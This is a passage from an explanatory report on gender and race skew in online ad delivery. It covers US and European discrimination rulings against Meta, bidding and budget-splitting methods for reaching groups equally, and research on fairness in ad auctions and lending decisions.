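The $8 campaign achieves parity by *levelling down*, since group A loses half its impressions and group B gains nothing. In *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, Baumann (2025) identifies other cases in which constraints meant to increase fairness leave some groups significantly worse off. Every row of the table satisfies an objective that requires only equal shares, so the objective should also set a minimum for each group or for the total.

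The case for making the advertiser pay for balance is that it chose the ad, benefits from the response and can decide how much a balanced audience is worth. But a small employer that pays $24 for a balanced campaign competes for staff with employers that pay $14 for a skewed one. Voluntary correction leaves the cost with conscientious advertisers, while compulsory correction may lead some employers to advertise fewer jobs.

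The platform is better placed to correct the skew because it sees every bid and runs the auction. It also earns money from the competition for women that causes the skew. It could pay for the correction by showing a woman a job ad even when a shop bid more, and giving up the difference. But it might not absorb that cost. Corpus and Koenecke say that advertisers who opt in to Meta's correction system, which followed a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department, face significantly higher costs.

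Public money makes most sense where the public benefits. If a government wants more women in science, it could pay the extra cost of advertising science careers to them instead of leaving that cost to a small careers website. Taxpayers already fund a state agency's own ads, so the agency must either ask for a larger budget or accept fewer applicants. For job, housing and credit ads, there is a stronger case for making the platform pay, because a single rule would then cover every advertiser and none could save money by ignoring the skew.

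### US law on a skew nobody intended

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers employment discrimination. As Lambrecht and Tucker explain, a firm commits *disparate treatment* if it treats a potential employee differently on a prohibited basis, such as sex. *Disparate impact* requires no intent to discriminate. It arises when a practice looks neutral but has a particularly negative effect on one group.

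Bidding 0.4 cents for everybody is not disparate treatment. It could have a disparate impact, but Lambrecht and Tucker wrote in 2019 that the law had not settled how targeted advertising fits these categories. An employer can also defend a practice as job-related and necessary to its business. Requiring drivers to pass a driving test easily meets that standard, but it is much less clear that saving money on advertising would.

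The federal government has since largely stopped pursuing disparate-impact cases. In April 2025, President Trump directed agencies to give them low priority in his executive order *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles complaints under Title VII, then moved to close its disparate-impact complaints by the end of September.

Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, though, and an executive order cannot repeal a statute, so private plaintiffs can still rely on it. It still appears in lawsuits about algorithms. Ortutay and Olson (2026), in *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers*, report one in which employees allege that Meta chose people for layoffs using scores that employees could not accumulate while on medical or parental leave. Meta denies this and says that people, not AI,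 made the decisions.

State and local laws offer another route. In February 2025 the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, sued Meta under District of Columbia law, alleging that Meta's system steered for-profit college ads towards Black users. The claim concerns how the platform treats different ads, so even a win might not settle whether a skew caused only by rivals' bids is unlawful.

Regulators would have trouble finding such a skew by inspecting software. Lambrecht and Tucker point out that the code behind their campaign would probably have shown only an attempt to keep the advertiser's costs down. To see the effect on women, a regulator would also need to know what other advertisers were bidding.

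### Indirect discrimination in Europe

European law makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* describes indirect discrimination as a seemingly neutral practice that disproportionately affects people of one gender. A defendant can justify the practice by showing that it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

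On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta's Irish subsidiary had indirectly discriminated through Facebook's job ads. The main evidence was a multi-country test by Global Witness. MediaLaws reports that 90.9% of the delivery of ads for typically male jobs, such as mechanic, went to men, and 78.6% for typically female jobs, such as preschool teacher, went to women. According to Anadolu Ajansı, the institute did not find discrimination by age.

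For anyone who runs such a system, the institute's reasoning matters more than the percentages. Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that represented the complainants, summarises it in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*. The outside test was enough to create a presumption of discrimination, so the complainants did not have to examine the algorithm itself. Meta failed to rebut that presumption, and could not rely on having meant no harm. The institute also held that Meta has a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and to neutralise it.

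France's equality body, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reports that it found indirect discrimination based on sex. The body gave Meta three months to respond with measures.

Neither body can force Meta to comply. Dotto (2025) reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* that the Dutch decision is not legally binding, although a court would have to consider it if the case went further. The French body, the Défenseur des droits, says in its *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026) that its decisions aren't binding either. It can order anyone who ignores a recommendation to act by a deadline, and can publish a report naming them if they still don't comply.

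The Dutch case was about predictions, since ads for different jobs skewed in opposite directions. But the definition of indirect discrimination doesn't depend on stereotypes, so it could also cover a bidding rule that shows an ad to fewer women only because they cost more to reach. Cost might be a weak defence, because in *Hill and Stapleton* (1998), a case about job-sharing, the EU's Court of Justice held that an employer cannot justify sex discrimination solely by the expense of avoiding it. Whether a court would apply that ruling to an advertising budget is an open question.

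Employers, as well as platforms, could be responsible for discrimination. The Dutch human rights institute, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, warns employers in a leaflet that they are responsible if an algorithm they use discriminates, even by accident.

### The rule that blocked the remedy

An employer trying to meet these duties might run separate campaigns for men and women, with enough money in each to reach equal numbers of each. Lambrecht and Tucker tried this remedy, but Facebook blocked their single-sex campaigns under its ban on job ads aimed at one sex. In its explanation, Facebook stressed the need to comply with federal discrimination law.

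The rule guards against employers who would run only the men's campaign, since a platform that checks each campaign separately can't tell them from employers who also run a matching campaign for women. But shops can still aim their ads at women and raise the price of reaching them, while the job advertiser isn't allowed to set aside more money for women in response. Meta told CNN, which published Dotto's report, that its limits on targeting job ads apply in the United States, Canada and more than 40 European countries and territories.

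Changing the platform's rule might not be enough. Lambrecht and Tucker say it is unclear how US law would treat a firm that used targeting to show its vacancies to more members of a protected group. In the Netherlands, the equality body says in a leaflet that algorithms that select people directly by sex are unlawful in the great majority of cases. An employer could therefore risk an indirect discrimination claim if it bids the same for everyone, and a direct discrimination claim if it bids more for women.

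Lambrecht and Tucker suggest that platforms offer to distribute an ad equally across groups, so that advertisers don't have to target by sex. A platform could also approve separate campaigns for men and women as a pair, on condition that they carry the same ad and run together. Until platforms offer one of these options, separate campaigns mainly help with ads outside the protected categories. The state agency could split its small-business campaign by gender on Google, and GetCalFresh could split its campaign by language, but an employer who wants to tell as many women as men about a vacancy generally cannot use separate campaigns to do so.

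## Correcting the skew from the bidder's side

An advertiser that is free to treat groups differently can correct a price effect itself. It can bid more for the more expensive group and less for the other, or run a separate campaign for each group and give the more expensive one a larger budget. It is difficult to work out the right amounts and to keep them right as prices change.

### Two bids instead of one

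Suppose the buyer with $14 wants as many impressions as possible, split equally between groups A and B. It should buy the cheapest impressions in each group, which it can do with a single bid per group. Rivals' bids for B start 0.2 cents higher than those for A, so the buyer's bid for B must also be 0.2 cents higher to win the same number.

If the bid for A is *a* cents, the A impressions cost 5,000*a*² cents and the B impressions cost 5,000*a*² + 2,000*a* cents. Setting the total to 1,400 cents gives *a* = 0.287. The buyer therefore bids about 0.29 cents for A and 0.49 cents for B, and wins 2,873 impressions in each group. The total is 5,746, compared with 6,000 when it bid the same for everyone.

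The general rule adds one number to the earlier rule, under which the buyer bid v / μ. The new number, λ, is what it is worth to the buyer to narrow the gap between the groups by one impression. Winning a B impression narrows the gap and winning an A impression widens it, so the rule becomes:

bid for A = (v − λ) / μ

bid for B = (v + λ) / μ

In the example, v is 1, μ is about 2.58 and λ is about 0.26. The buyer bids as though a B impression were worth 1.26 ordinary impressions and an A impression 0.74. If delivery would be equal anyway, λ is zero and both bids equal v / μ.

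To equalise impressions between groups, the advertiser adds or subtracts the same number of cents for everyone in a group, however likely they are to click. To equalise clicks, it changes bids by a percentage, to v(1 − λ) / μ for one group and v(1 + λ) / μ for the other, because people who are more likely to click count for more towards parity.

An advertiser can also stop short of parity. The table shows the best bids for several targets, all with $14.

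| B's share of impressions | Bid for A | Bid for B | A impressions | B impressions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% (no correction) | 0.40 cents | 0.40 cents | 4,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| 40% | 0.36 cents | 0.44 cents | 3,575 | 2,384 | 5,959 |
| 45% | 0.32 cents | 0.46 cents | 3,231 | 2,643 | 5,874 |
| 50% | 0.29 cents | 0.49 cents | 2,873 | 2,873 | 5,746 |

The buyer loses only 41 impressions by raising B's share from 33% to 40%, but loses 128 over the last five percentage points. At the start, the most expensive A and B impressions that the buyer wins both cost 0.4 cents, so swapping one for the other costs almost nothing. The swaps get more expensive as the two bids move apart.

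Parity reduces total impressions by 4% here, but the reduction can be much larger. If rivals' bids for B ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 cents, the neutral buyer would win 5,148 A impressions and 148 B impressions. Parity would give each group 2,000, reducing the total by about a quarter.

### Finding the right bids without seeing rivals' prices

A real advertiser doesn't know how rivals' bids are spread, so it can't solve for the two bids in advance. *The Parity Ray Regularizer for Pacing in Auction Markets* (Celli, Kroer and colleagues, 2021) shows how software can learn them during the campaign. Like ordinary pacing software, it adjusts all its bids to keep spending on schedule. After each auction, it also compares the mix of people reached with the target mix. If it has reached too many people in A, it lowers its bids for A and raises them for B. The software needs each person's group and the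 value of the impression, but it learns prices only from the auctions it wins.

Celli and colleagues prove that the software's total shortfall against the best plan in hindsight grows no faster than the square root of the number of auctions. The guaranteed limit on the average shortfall per auction therefore halves when the number of auctions quadruples. The proof assumes that the distribution of prices doesn't change.

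They tested the method on records from one campaign at a large internet advertising company, using types of mobile device as the groups. In one test, three device makers supplied 50%, 30% and 20% of the impressions, and the method kept delivery close to a target of 10%, 30% and 60%. In another, they made one of two device types slightly cheaper. Ordinary pacing software bought almost only the cheaper type, while the new method stayed close to an even split.

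The method penalises an uneven mix but doesn't forbid one, so the software will leave some skew if parity costs more than the penalty. The penalty is also zero for a campaign that buys nothing, so only the value of the impressions stops the software from evening out the mix by buying fewer impressions for the group that gets more. This is another reason to set a minimum for each group.

Advertisers who can't program their own bids can get a similar result by splitting the budget between separate campaigns for each group. In the example, a budget of $7 for each group gives B only 37% of the impressions. Equal impressions require $4.13 for A and $9.87 for B. The advertiser can approach these amounts by dividing each week's budget in proportion to each campaign's price per impression the week before. B's share then rises from 37% to 45%, 48% and 49%. It rises gradually because each increase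 in B's budget buys more expensive impressions than the last.

Some platforms also let advertisers adjust bids by group within a single campaign. Meta's *Value Rules*, updated in April 2026, describes a setting that raises bids for a chosen age group or gender by up to 1,000%, or lowers them by up to 90%. If Meta's software paces bids as in the $14 example, raising the bid for B by 70% would make delivery almost equal. An advertiser balancing age and gender would need a rule for each combination, because only the first rule that fits a person applies. Meta built the setting for businesses that earn more from some customers than from others, so shops can also use it to bid more for women.

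### Keeping the numbers even after every auction

A campaign can be balanced over a month but lopsided on most days. Nasr and Tschantz designed a stricter rule for an advertiser that wants to pass an audit at any moment or might have to stop early. After every auction, the number of impressions the advertiser has won for men and the number for women may differ by no more than a fixed limit, K.

The advertiser in their earlier example values each showing at 20 and faces rival bids of 5 for men and 21 for women. Suppose K is 1, and a woman arrives, followed by two men. If the advertiser doesn't win the woman, it can win only one of the men, for a profit of 15. If it does win her, it loses 1 but can win both men, for a total profit of 29. It should therefore be willing to pay up to 35 for the woman, which is 20 for the showing itself plus the 15 in profit from the second man. Without the limit,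 it would have made 30, so the limit reduces its profit by 1.

The limit can also lower a bid. If the advertiser expects two men in a row and no women, it can win only one of them, so it should bid less than 20 for the first in case the second is cheaper.

Both cases follow from one formula:

bid = v + δ(W − L)

W is the advertiser's expected profit from later auctions if it wins this one, L is the same figure if it loses, and δ is the probability that the campaign continues to another auction. The advertiser bids nothing when a win would break the limit.

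To calculate W and L, the advertiser needs to know men's share of the people who will arrive, the distribution of rivals' bids for each sex, the number of rivals and how long the campaign is likely to last. It must also know each person's gender before bidding. Nasr and Tschantz also assume an unlimited budget, whereas Celli and colleagues build the budget into their method.

Nasr and Tschantz tested the rule in simulations with ten bidders per auction. One set used bids from Yahoo search auctions in 2002 and 2003. Those records had no information about viewers, so prices in this set were the same for men and women, and it couldn't test a price effect. Another set used invented data in which rivals typically bid about three times as much for women as for men.

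The cost of parity depended on the settings. With a loose limit, the advertiser made almost as much profit as it would have without one. It did worse as women became scarcer, because each woman it failed to win also kept it from bidding for a man. It still did better than a bidder that always bid its full value and dropped out whenever it reached the limit. Real campaigns would probably lose less than the one with invented prices, which had a 200% premium for women, since Mehrjoo and colleagues found a typical premium of 14% on Facebook.

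Nasr and Tschantz also offer a looser rule, modelled on the "four-fifths" test that US regulators use for hiring. The fraction of women's impressions that the ad wins can differ from the fraction of men's, but only up to a set ratio. This suits an audience that is mostly men or mostly women, where equal numbers of impressions would be an odd target.

### Balancing votes in two city elections

In 2019, Gelauff and colleagues ran Facebook ads in Durham and Greensboro, North Carolina, for participatory budgeting elections, in which residents vote on which public projects to fund. They wanted the people who voted, rather than the people who saw the ads, to match each city's adults by race and age.

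They first struggled to reach the right people. In Durham, where 37% of residents were African American, they aimed one campaign at users whom Facebook had linked to African American culture. Only 21% of the resulting votes came from African Americans. Even spending the whole budget on this campaign would leave African Americans under-represented, so no division of the budget can fix the problem. A campaign aimed at everybody brought in more African American votes per dollar than the targeted one.

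The researchers then uploaded names from the public voter register, which records race. African Americans cast 69% of the votes from the resulting Durham campaign. In Greensboro, campaigns built from lists of three age groups each drew 91% to 100% of their votes from the intended group. Voter lists leave out unregistered residents, so the researchers added a campaign for everyone in Greensboro who wasn't on any of the lists.

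Even accurate campaigns differed greatly in how many votes each dollar brought. In Greensboro, the two lists covered African American voters and all other voters, and a dollar spent on one list brought more than six times as many votes as a dollar spent on the other. Equalising votes between groups can therefore require a much more uneven budget than equalising impressions.

Dividing the audience can itself raise costs. When the researchers replaced a campaign of about $100 a day with four campaigns of $25, each aimed at a random quarter of the same list, the average cost per click rose and varied more. Costs returned to about their earlier level when the researchers restored the large campaign, so the audience hadn't simply grown tired of the ad.

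Gelauff and colleagues therefore designed an algorithm that sorts many small groups into a few campaigns and sets each campaign's budget. The advertiser must know how many votes a dollar buys in each group and how the platform will divide a campaign's spending among its groups. The algorithm assumes that each group's share of the spending stays the same whatever the budget. That assumption fails in the $14 example, where B gets none of the spending at $2 and 43% at $14. On Facebook, groups' shares of spending ranged from 0.4 to 1.6 times their shares of the voter list, so treating the two as equal was a rough approximation.

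The researchers simulated the algorithm on the Greensboro data, with 12 groups defined by race, age and gender. The table shows how many groups would have received at least a given fraction of their proportional share of the votes.

| Part of proportional share required | Groups satisfied, two campaigns | Cost per vote, two campaigns | Groups satisfied, four campaigns | Cost per vote, four campaigns |
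|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11 | $23.73 | 12 | $22.47 |
| 70% | 10 | $32.07 | 12 | $25.09 |
| 90% | 9 | $39.30 | 11 | $30.62 |
| 100% | 9 | $43.67 | 11 | $34.02 |

With four campaigns, moving from half of a proportional share to a full one raises the cost per vote by about 50%. These costs are uncertain because some groups cast few votes and the researchers counted one vote for any group that had none. They also tested the algorithm on the same data they had fitted it to.

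The Greensboro campaigns show why the algorithm also had to include gender, since balancing two attributes can leave a large skew in a third. The researchers had aimed the campaigns by age or race only. In the campaign aimed at voters who weren't African American, women made up 55% of the list but cast 86% of the votes.

### A state agency's search campaign

Corpus and Koenecke tested a budget split on a campaign that was already running. The state agency they worked with was using Google search ads to bring people to its small-business website. It had one campaign that bid for clicks and another for conversions, each with about $65 a day. In earlier tests by Imana and colleagues, budget splits had reached more people in every group than Meta's correction system did, and at lower cost.

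A split between men and women would have missed everyone whose gender Google lists as unknown. Google doesn't let advertisers target these users alone, but an advertiser that excludes women still reaches men and unknown users together. Corpus and Koenecke used this to replace each original campaign with four, which ran in two alternating pairs:

- women only, alongside men and unknown users
- men only, alongside women and unknown users

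Only one pair ran at a time, so no two campaigns competed for the same person. The pairs alternated across days of the week and times of day. Half the money went to the campaigns that included men and half to those that included women. The original campaigns had run for 31 weeks in 2024, and the new ones ran for six weeks in early 2025.

The table gives men's share among users whose gender Google had labelled.

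| Men's share of | Original campaign | One gender plus unknown users | One gender only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending, click campaign | 0.563 | 0.532 | 0.499 |
| Impressions, click campaign | 0.550 | 0.547 | 0.522 |
| Impressions, conversion campaign | 0.486 | 0.494 | 0.526 |

In the click campaign, the single-gender ads split the money almost exactly in half, but 52% of impressions went to men. This implies that an impression cost about 10% more when shown to a woman than to a man, the same pattern as in the $14 example. Giving women's campaigns about 52% of the money would have been a better next step.

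The same thing explains the over-correction in the conversion campaign. It originally leaned slightly towards women, at 48.6% men. Equal budgets for single-gender ads pushed it to 52.6% men, which is further from parity.

Corpus and Koenecke recommend including unknown users as a compromise that reduces skew at a lower cost. The evidence that it reduces skew is weak. In the click campaign, men's share fell from 0.550 to 0.547, with a 99% confidence interval from 0.533 to 0.561, so it may not have changed. In the conversion campaign, the new share of 0.494 is compatible with both parity and the original 0.486. Public campaigns still have a good reason to include these users, who may need the service too.

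The cost results are clearer. A thousand impressions cost least in the original campaigns, more in those that combined one gender with unknown users, and most in the single-gender ones. Under single-gender targeting, impressions shown to women cost more than those shown to men, and including unknown users narrowed that gap. But the old and new campaigns ran at different times of year, and Google's software takes time to optimize delivery of a new campaign, so splitting campaigns by gender may not account for the whole increase. Alternating the original and split campaigns within the same weeks would give a fairer comparison.

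### How a correction can fail

Meta doesn't let advertisers target job ads by gender, and according to its *Bid Multipliers*, housing, job and credit advertisers can't adjust their bids by age or gender either. Other restrictions are harder to notice. Corpus and Koenecke point out that Google's advertising grants for non-profits cap bids at $2 a click, which can be too low to reach a more expensive group. If a campaign for that group keeps failing to spend its budget, that is a sign of such a cap, and raising the budget won't help.

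Missing or wrong labels cause a different failure, in which the budgets look right but the ads reach the wrong people. The Durham campaign, for example, drew 21% of its votes from the group it targeted. The platform's reports may not reveal the problem, since they rely on the same labels. Gelauff and colleagues found it by surveying voters about themselves.

An advertiser with no labels can still reduce a price effect by randomizing its bids. Ghosh, McAfee and colleagues (2009) developed this method at Yahoo in *Bidding for Representative Allocations for Display Advertising*, for publishers that had promised advertisers a set number of impressions and didn't want to give them only the cheapest ones. In the purest version, the buyer enters a random fraction of auctions and bids high enough to win all of them. In the $14 example, it could afford about 12% of the auctions and would win 1,167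 impressions from each group. The groups would be equal, but both would get fewer impressions than before the correction, when B had 2,000. The paper also describes milder versions that mix high and low bids. None of them can give B more than half of the impressions in this example, because any bid high enough to win an expensive impression would also win a cheap one.

A correction that works at first can fail when prices change. Suppose shops' bidding before Christmas adds 0.1 cents to every rival bid for B. If the buyer keeps its bids at 0.29 and 0.49 cents, B's share drops from 50% to 39% and $2.50 of the budget goes unspent. If the buyer instead keeps its budgets for A and B fixed, the B campaign raises its bid and B's share drops only to 45%. Budgeting $10.80 for B and $3.20 for A restores parity, with 2,531 impressions for each group.

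A share that gradually falls while the settings stay the same is a sign that prices are drifting. But an advertiser shouldn't react to every small change. After six weeks, the agency's figures for single-gender ads in the click campaign were still uncertain by more than a percentage point either way, so changing the budgets every few days would mostly have meant responding to random variation.

Prices can also rise because other advertisers are making the same correction. Suppose two employers with $14 each compete for groups A and B, against the same rivals as before. If both bid the same for everyone, their bids settle at about 0.43 cents, and they pay that for every impression because each is the other's strongest rival. If both instead require equal numbers from each group, their bids settle at 0.33 cents for A and 0.53 cents for B. The correction still works, since B gets 3,275 job ads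 from the two employers together instead of 2,275. But the price of reaching B rises by almost a quarter, partly because the employers are bidding against each other.

In Nasr and Tschantz's simulations, the ad exchange earned more as more advertisers adopted parity rules. An advertiser may be competing with others that follow such rules if shifting money towards the more expensive group keeps raising the price there but hardly changes the group's share, and if the price stays high after the busy shopping season. It can limit its costs by deciding in advance how much extra it will pay for that group and accepting a share somewhat below parity when the price exceeds that limit.

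## Why fair bidders do not make a fair auction, and auction rules that help

Dwork and Ilvento (2018) proved in *Fairness Under Composition* that advertisers who each bid fairly can still produce unfair results when they compete for the same slot. Because requiring fair bids is not enough, other researchers have tried to change the auction itself.

### Two equally qualified people

The proof uses *individual fairness*, which requires that people who are similar for some purpose have similar chances of a good outcome. For each kind of ad, a number between 0 and 1 measures how different two people are. An advertiser is fair if its chances of bidding on any two people differ by no more than the number for that pair.

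Suppose Ana and Beth are equally qualified for a job, so the difference between them is 0 for job ads. A jobs advertiser bids on each with probability 0.5. Ana has just moved house and Beth hasn't, so the difference between them is 0.6 for household-goods ads. A household-goods advertiser bids on Ana with probability 0.8 and on Beth with probability 0.2. Both advertisers are fair.

There is one slot, and the household-goods advertiser wins it whenever both bid. The job ad therefore appears only if the household-goods advertiser stays out and the jobs advertiser bids:

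Ana: (1 − 0.8) × 0.5 = 0.1

Beth: (1 − 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.4

Beth is four times as likely as Ana to see the job ad. In general, suppose the stronger bidder bids on the two people with probabilities p and q, and the weaker bidder bids on each with probability r. The two people's chances of seeing the weaker bidder's ad then differ by (p − q) × r, which is zero only if the stronger bidder is equally likely to bid on both people or the weaker bidder never bids.

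Breaking ties with a coin flip would narrow the gap but not close it, since Ana would see the job ad with probability 0.3 and Beth with probability 0.45. Letting the job ad win every tie would close the gap, since both women would see the job ad with probability 0.5. But then two people equally interested in household goods would see different numbers of ads for them if one was better qualified for jobs. Many people would accept that because missing a household-goods ad matters little, but it is harder to accept when the two ads are for a job and a flat.

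Dwork and Ilvento's general theorem is that, for any two kinds of ad and any way of choosing between two bids, some pair of fair advertisers will produce an unfair result. The theorem assumes that each kind of ad distinguishes between at least some people, that the advertisers decide independently whether to bid, and that a lone bidder always gets the slot. Other pairs of fair advertisers can produce fair results. For example, Ana and Beth would have seen the job ad equally often if the household-goods advertiser had bid on them equally often.

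Prices don't appear in the proof. In an ad auction, they determine who wins when both advertisers bid, but a fixed order of priority would have the same effect.

### Drawing the advertiser at random

Dwork and Ilvento's remedy is for the platform to pick one advertiser at random before anyone bids, using the same odds for every person. Only that advertiser then decides whether to show its ad. Since Ana's interest in furniture no longer affects whether the platform picks the jobs advertiser, she and Beth have the same chance of seeing the job ad. The table compares this method with the two ways of breaking ties, assuming each advertiser has a 50% chance of being picked.

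| How the platform chooses | Ana: job ad | Ana: household ad | Ana: no ad | Beth: job ad | Beth: household ad | Beth: no ad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household ad wins ties | 10% | 80% | 10% | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Coin flip for ties | 30% | 60% | 10% | 45% | 15% | 40% |
| Random draw first | 25% | 40% | 35% | 25% | 10% | 65% |

The main drawback is that the platform shows far fewer ads. In this example, the random draw cuts the total by a third compared with letting the household ad win ties. If the household-goods advertiser pays 2 cents per impression and the jobs advertiser 1 cent, revenue falls by 40%. The ads also become less relevant, because Ana sees half as many of the household ads that suit her.

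The platform can't fill the empty slots by offering them to the other advertiser. The household-goods advertiser turns down Beth more often than it turns down Ana, so Beth would get more of the leftover slots, and the results would be the same as with the coin flip. Weighting the draw towards whoever pays more isn't safe either. If the household-goods advertiser had an 80% chance of being drawn, Ana and Beth would each see the job ad 10% of the time, but Beth would have lost three-quarters of her chances to see it and Ana would have gained none.

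The random draw is practical because the platform can run it without changing how advertisers choose whom to bid on, and advertisers don't have to share information. The alternative is for the losing bidder to adjust its bidding to compensate. If the jobs advertiser always bid on Ana and bid on Beth a quarter of the time, Ana and Beth would each see its ad with probability 0.2. But the advertiser would need to know how often its rival bids on each of them.

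### When parity for women leaves out mothers

Equal delivery to men and women can hide this kind of exclusion. Suppose a job ad reaches 50 of 100 men. Of 100 women, 30 have a new baby, and a household-goods advertiser always outbids the employer for them. The employer reaches 35 of the other 70 women, notices the gap and raises its bids for women until it reaches 50. The ad now reaches as many women as men, but none of the 30 new mothers see it.

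Dwork and Ilvento point out that the employer may be unable to detect this, because it is unlikely to have data on who is a parent and may be forbidden to collect such data. The household-goods advertiser can legitimately target the same people. This campaign would satisfy a parity rule like those in the previous section.

Competition can also hide deliberate discrimination. In another of their examples, an employer wants men for a technical role. It aggressively advertises a second role, in teamwork management, for which more women qualify. The second ad takes up ad slots shown to women, so fewer women see the ad for the technical job. An auditor who checked each ad's bids separately might find nothing wrong.

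### Lenders that are fair one at a time

Fair decisions can also add up to an unfair result when nobody is competing for a slot. *Fairness under Competition* (Gradwohl, Shapira and Tennenholtz, 2025) studies two lenders that decide separately whom to offer a loan. Each lender is fair in the sense that it turns down the same percentage of creditworthy people in two groups. The paper examines how many creditworthy people get no offer from either lender.

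Suppose two lenders each wrongly reject 20% of creditworthy applicants in each of two groups. For group 0, both lenders buy the same prediction software from another company, so they reject the same people, and 20% get no offer. For group 1, each lender uses its own software and their mistakes are independent, so 4% (20% of 20%) get no offer, which is 16 percentage points lower than for group 0.

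The general formula is:

gap = σ₁ × σ₂ × |ρ₀ − ρ₁|

The chance that both lenders miss a creditworthy member of a group is β₁β₂ + ρσ₁σ₂. Here β is a lender's miss rate, σ is √(β(1 − β)), which is 0.4 for each lender, and ρ is the correlation between the two lenders' decisions about the group's creditworthy members. The correlation is 1 if the decisions are identical and 0 if they are independent. Only ρ differs between the groups, so the gap is σ₁σ₂ times the difference in ρ, or 0.4 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.16.

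This gap comes from correlated decisions, not prices. The lenders don't outbid each other, and an offer from one doesn't prevent an offer from the other. More accurate predictions by the lenders would shrink the gap, whereas a price effect can occur even when every prediction is correct.

The same 16-point gap can arise without shared software. If both lenders serve everyone in group 1 but each serves a different half of group 0, people in group 1 have two chances of an offer and people in group 0 have one. The gap also depends on how much a second offer is worth. In the formula it is worth nothing, but if it were worth as much as the first, the gap would disappear.

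Gradwohl and colleagues also show that making each lender fairer can widen the overall gap. Suppose the first lender serves everyone and approves all creditworthy people in group 0 but misses 20% of those in group 1. The second lender serves only group 1 and never makes a mistake, so every creditworthy person gets an offer from somebody. If the first lender equalises its miss rates by also turning down 20% of creditworthy people in group 0, those people get no offer, and nobody in group 1 gains. In another example, the gap widens only because one group does better while the other stays the same, so a wider gap doesn't always mean the adjustment did harm.

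The researchers tested how often such adjustments backfire, using about 890,000 loans made through Lending Club, a US peer-to-peer lender, between 2007 and 2015. They trained simple models to predict repayment, made each model fairer with standard software, and compared the overall gap before and after. They repeated each test 500 times. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for how often the adjustment widened the gap.

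| The two lenders | 300 training loans | 10,000 training loans | 100,000 training loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different types of model, same data | 75–82% | 49–58% | 26–34% |
| Same type of model, different data | 76–83% | 35–44% | 13–19% |
| Different types of model and data | 74–81% | 36–44% | 14–21% |
| One serves everyone, the other only one group | 52–60% | 5–10% | 0% |

The adjustment usually backfired when there was little data, but only in a minority of runs with 100,000 loans. These percentages don't measure the size of the harm, and in the one run that Gradwohl and colleagues describe in detail, the gap grew from 0.02% to only 0.44%. The data contained no information on race or sex, so the two groups were people with and without a mortgage. The experiment is good evidence that the problem can occur outside theory, but it shows little about how much the problem matters for any disadvantaged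 group.

A similar correlation could arise in advertising, because one platform's model predicts responses for every employer. If that model underestimates a woman's interest in engineering, she may miss all the engineering ads, whereas separate models would probably make different mistakes.

### Limits on each advertiser's delivery

To see how an auction could correct a price effect, suppose an employer bids 6 cents to show its ad to anyone. A shop bids 5 cents to reach a man and 7 cents to reach a woman. If the highest bid wins, the employer reaches every man and no women.

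In *Toward Controlling Discrimination in Online Ad Auctions*, Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi propose that the platform set limits on each group's share of an advertiser's delivery. To meet them, the platform raises or lowers the advertiser's bids for some groups by a fixed amount before picking the highest bid. Adding 1.1 cents to the employer's bids for women would let it beat the shop. The limits can differ between advertisers, so a platform could require balanced delivery of job ads while letting the shop advertise only to women. Within each group, an employer can still bid more for the people it most wants to reach.

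The platform first converts the bids into "virtual values", a standard tool in auction theory that accounts for the revenue the platform can expect from each bidder. Celis and colleagues prove that adding the right amounts to these values gives the highest revenue of any truthful auction that stays within the limits. The right amounts are hard to find because a boost for one advertiser lowers every rival's share. Their algorithm therefore searches for the most profitable shares within the limits, then works out the amounts that produce them.

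They tested the method on the Yahoo search bids that Nasr and Tschantz also used, with related keywords standing in for groups of people. The test covered 3,282 keyword pairs on which ordinary auctions gave lopsided results. Making every advertiser win both keywords in a pair equally often reduced revenue by less than 5% and barely changed how many auctions each advertiser won in total.

The cost was low partly because many of the bids were close. An advertiser that bids slightly more than its rival for men and slightly less for women will reach only men, but showing its ad to a more balanced audience costs the platform almost nothing. Balance costs more where rivals pay much more for one group than for the other.

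In the shop example, suppose 100 men and 100 women visit. The winning bids total $13 when the highest bid wins, and $12 if the employer reaches everyone, only 50 men and 50 women, or nobody. Those last three results all satisfy a rule that limits only shares, so the platform could level down at no extra cost unless there were also a minimum for the employer's total delivery.

The platform must also know each person's group and the distribution of every advertiser's bids for each group. Celis and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't handle campaigns that start and stop at different times. An advertiser could also comply with the limits but design an ad to appeal to only one group.

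Adjusting bids by group resembles the best rule for a platform that decides from predictions alone. Baumann reports that under several common definitions of fairness, including parity, such a platform should show an ad to everyone whose predicted response exceeds a threshold set separately for each group.

### Giving lower bids a chance

Highest-bid-wins auctions turn tiny differences in bids into large differences in delivery. Another approach reduces this effect by giving several advertisers a chance of winning. In the simplest version, *proportional allocation*, an ad's chance of appearing is its bid divided by the total of all bids (Chawla, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2019, *Multi-Category Fairness in Sponsored Search Auctions*).

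Proportional allocation wastes a lot of value when there are many low bids. If one advertiser bids 10 cents and a hundred others bid 1 cent each, its ad appears only 9% of the time, and the average winning bid is 1.8 cents. *Individual Fairness in Advertising Auctions through Inverse Proportionality* (Chawla and Jagadeesan, 2020) presents a rule that avoids this. The rule starts by giving every ad a 100% chance of appearing. Because there is only one slot, it then reduces the chances until they add up to 100%, taking more from the lower bids.

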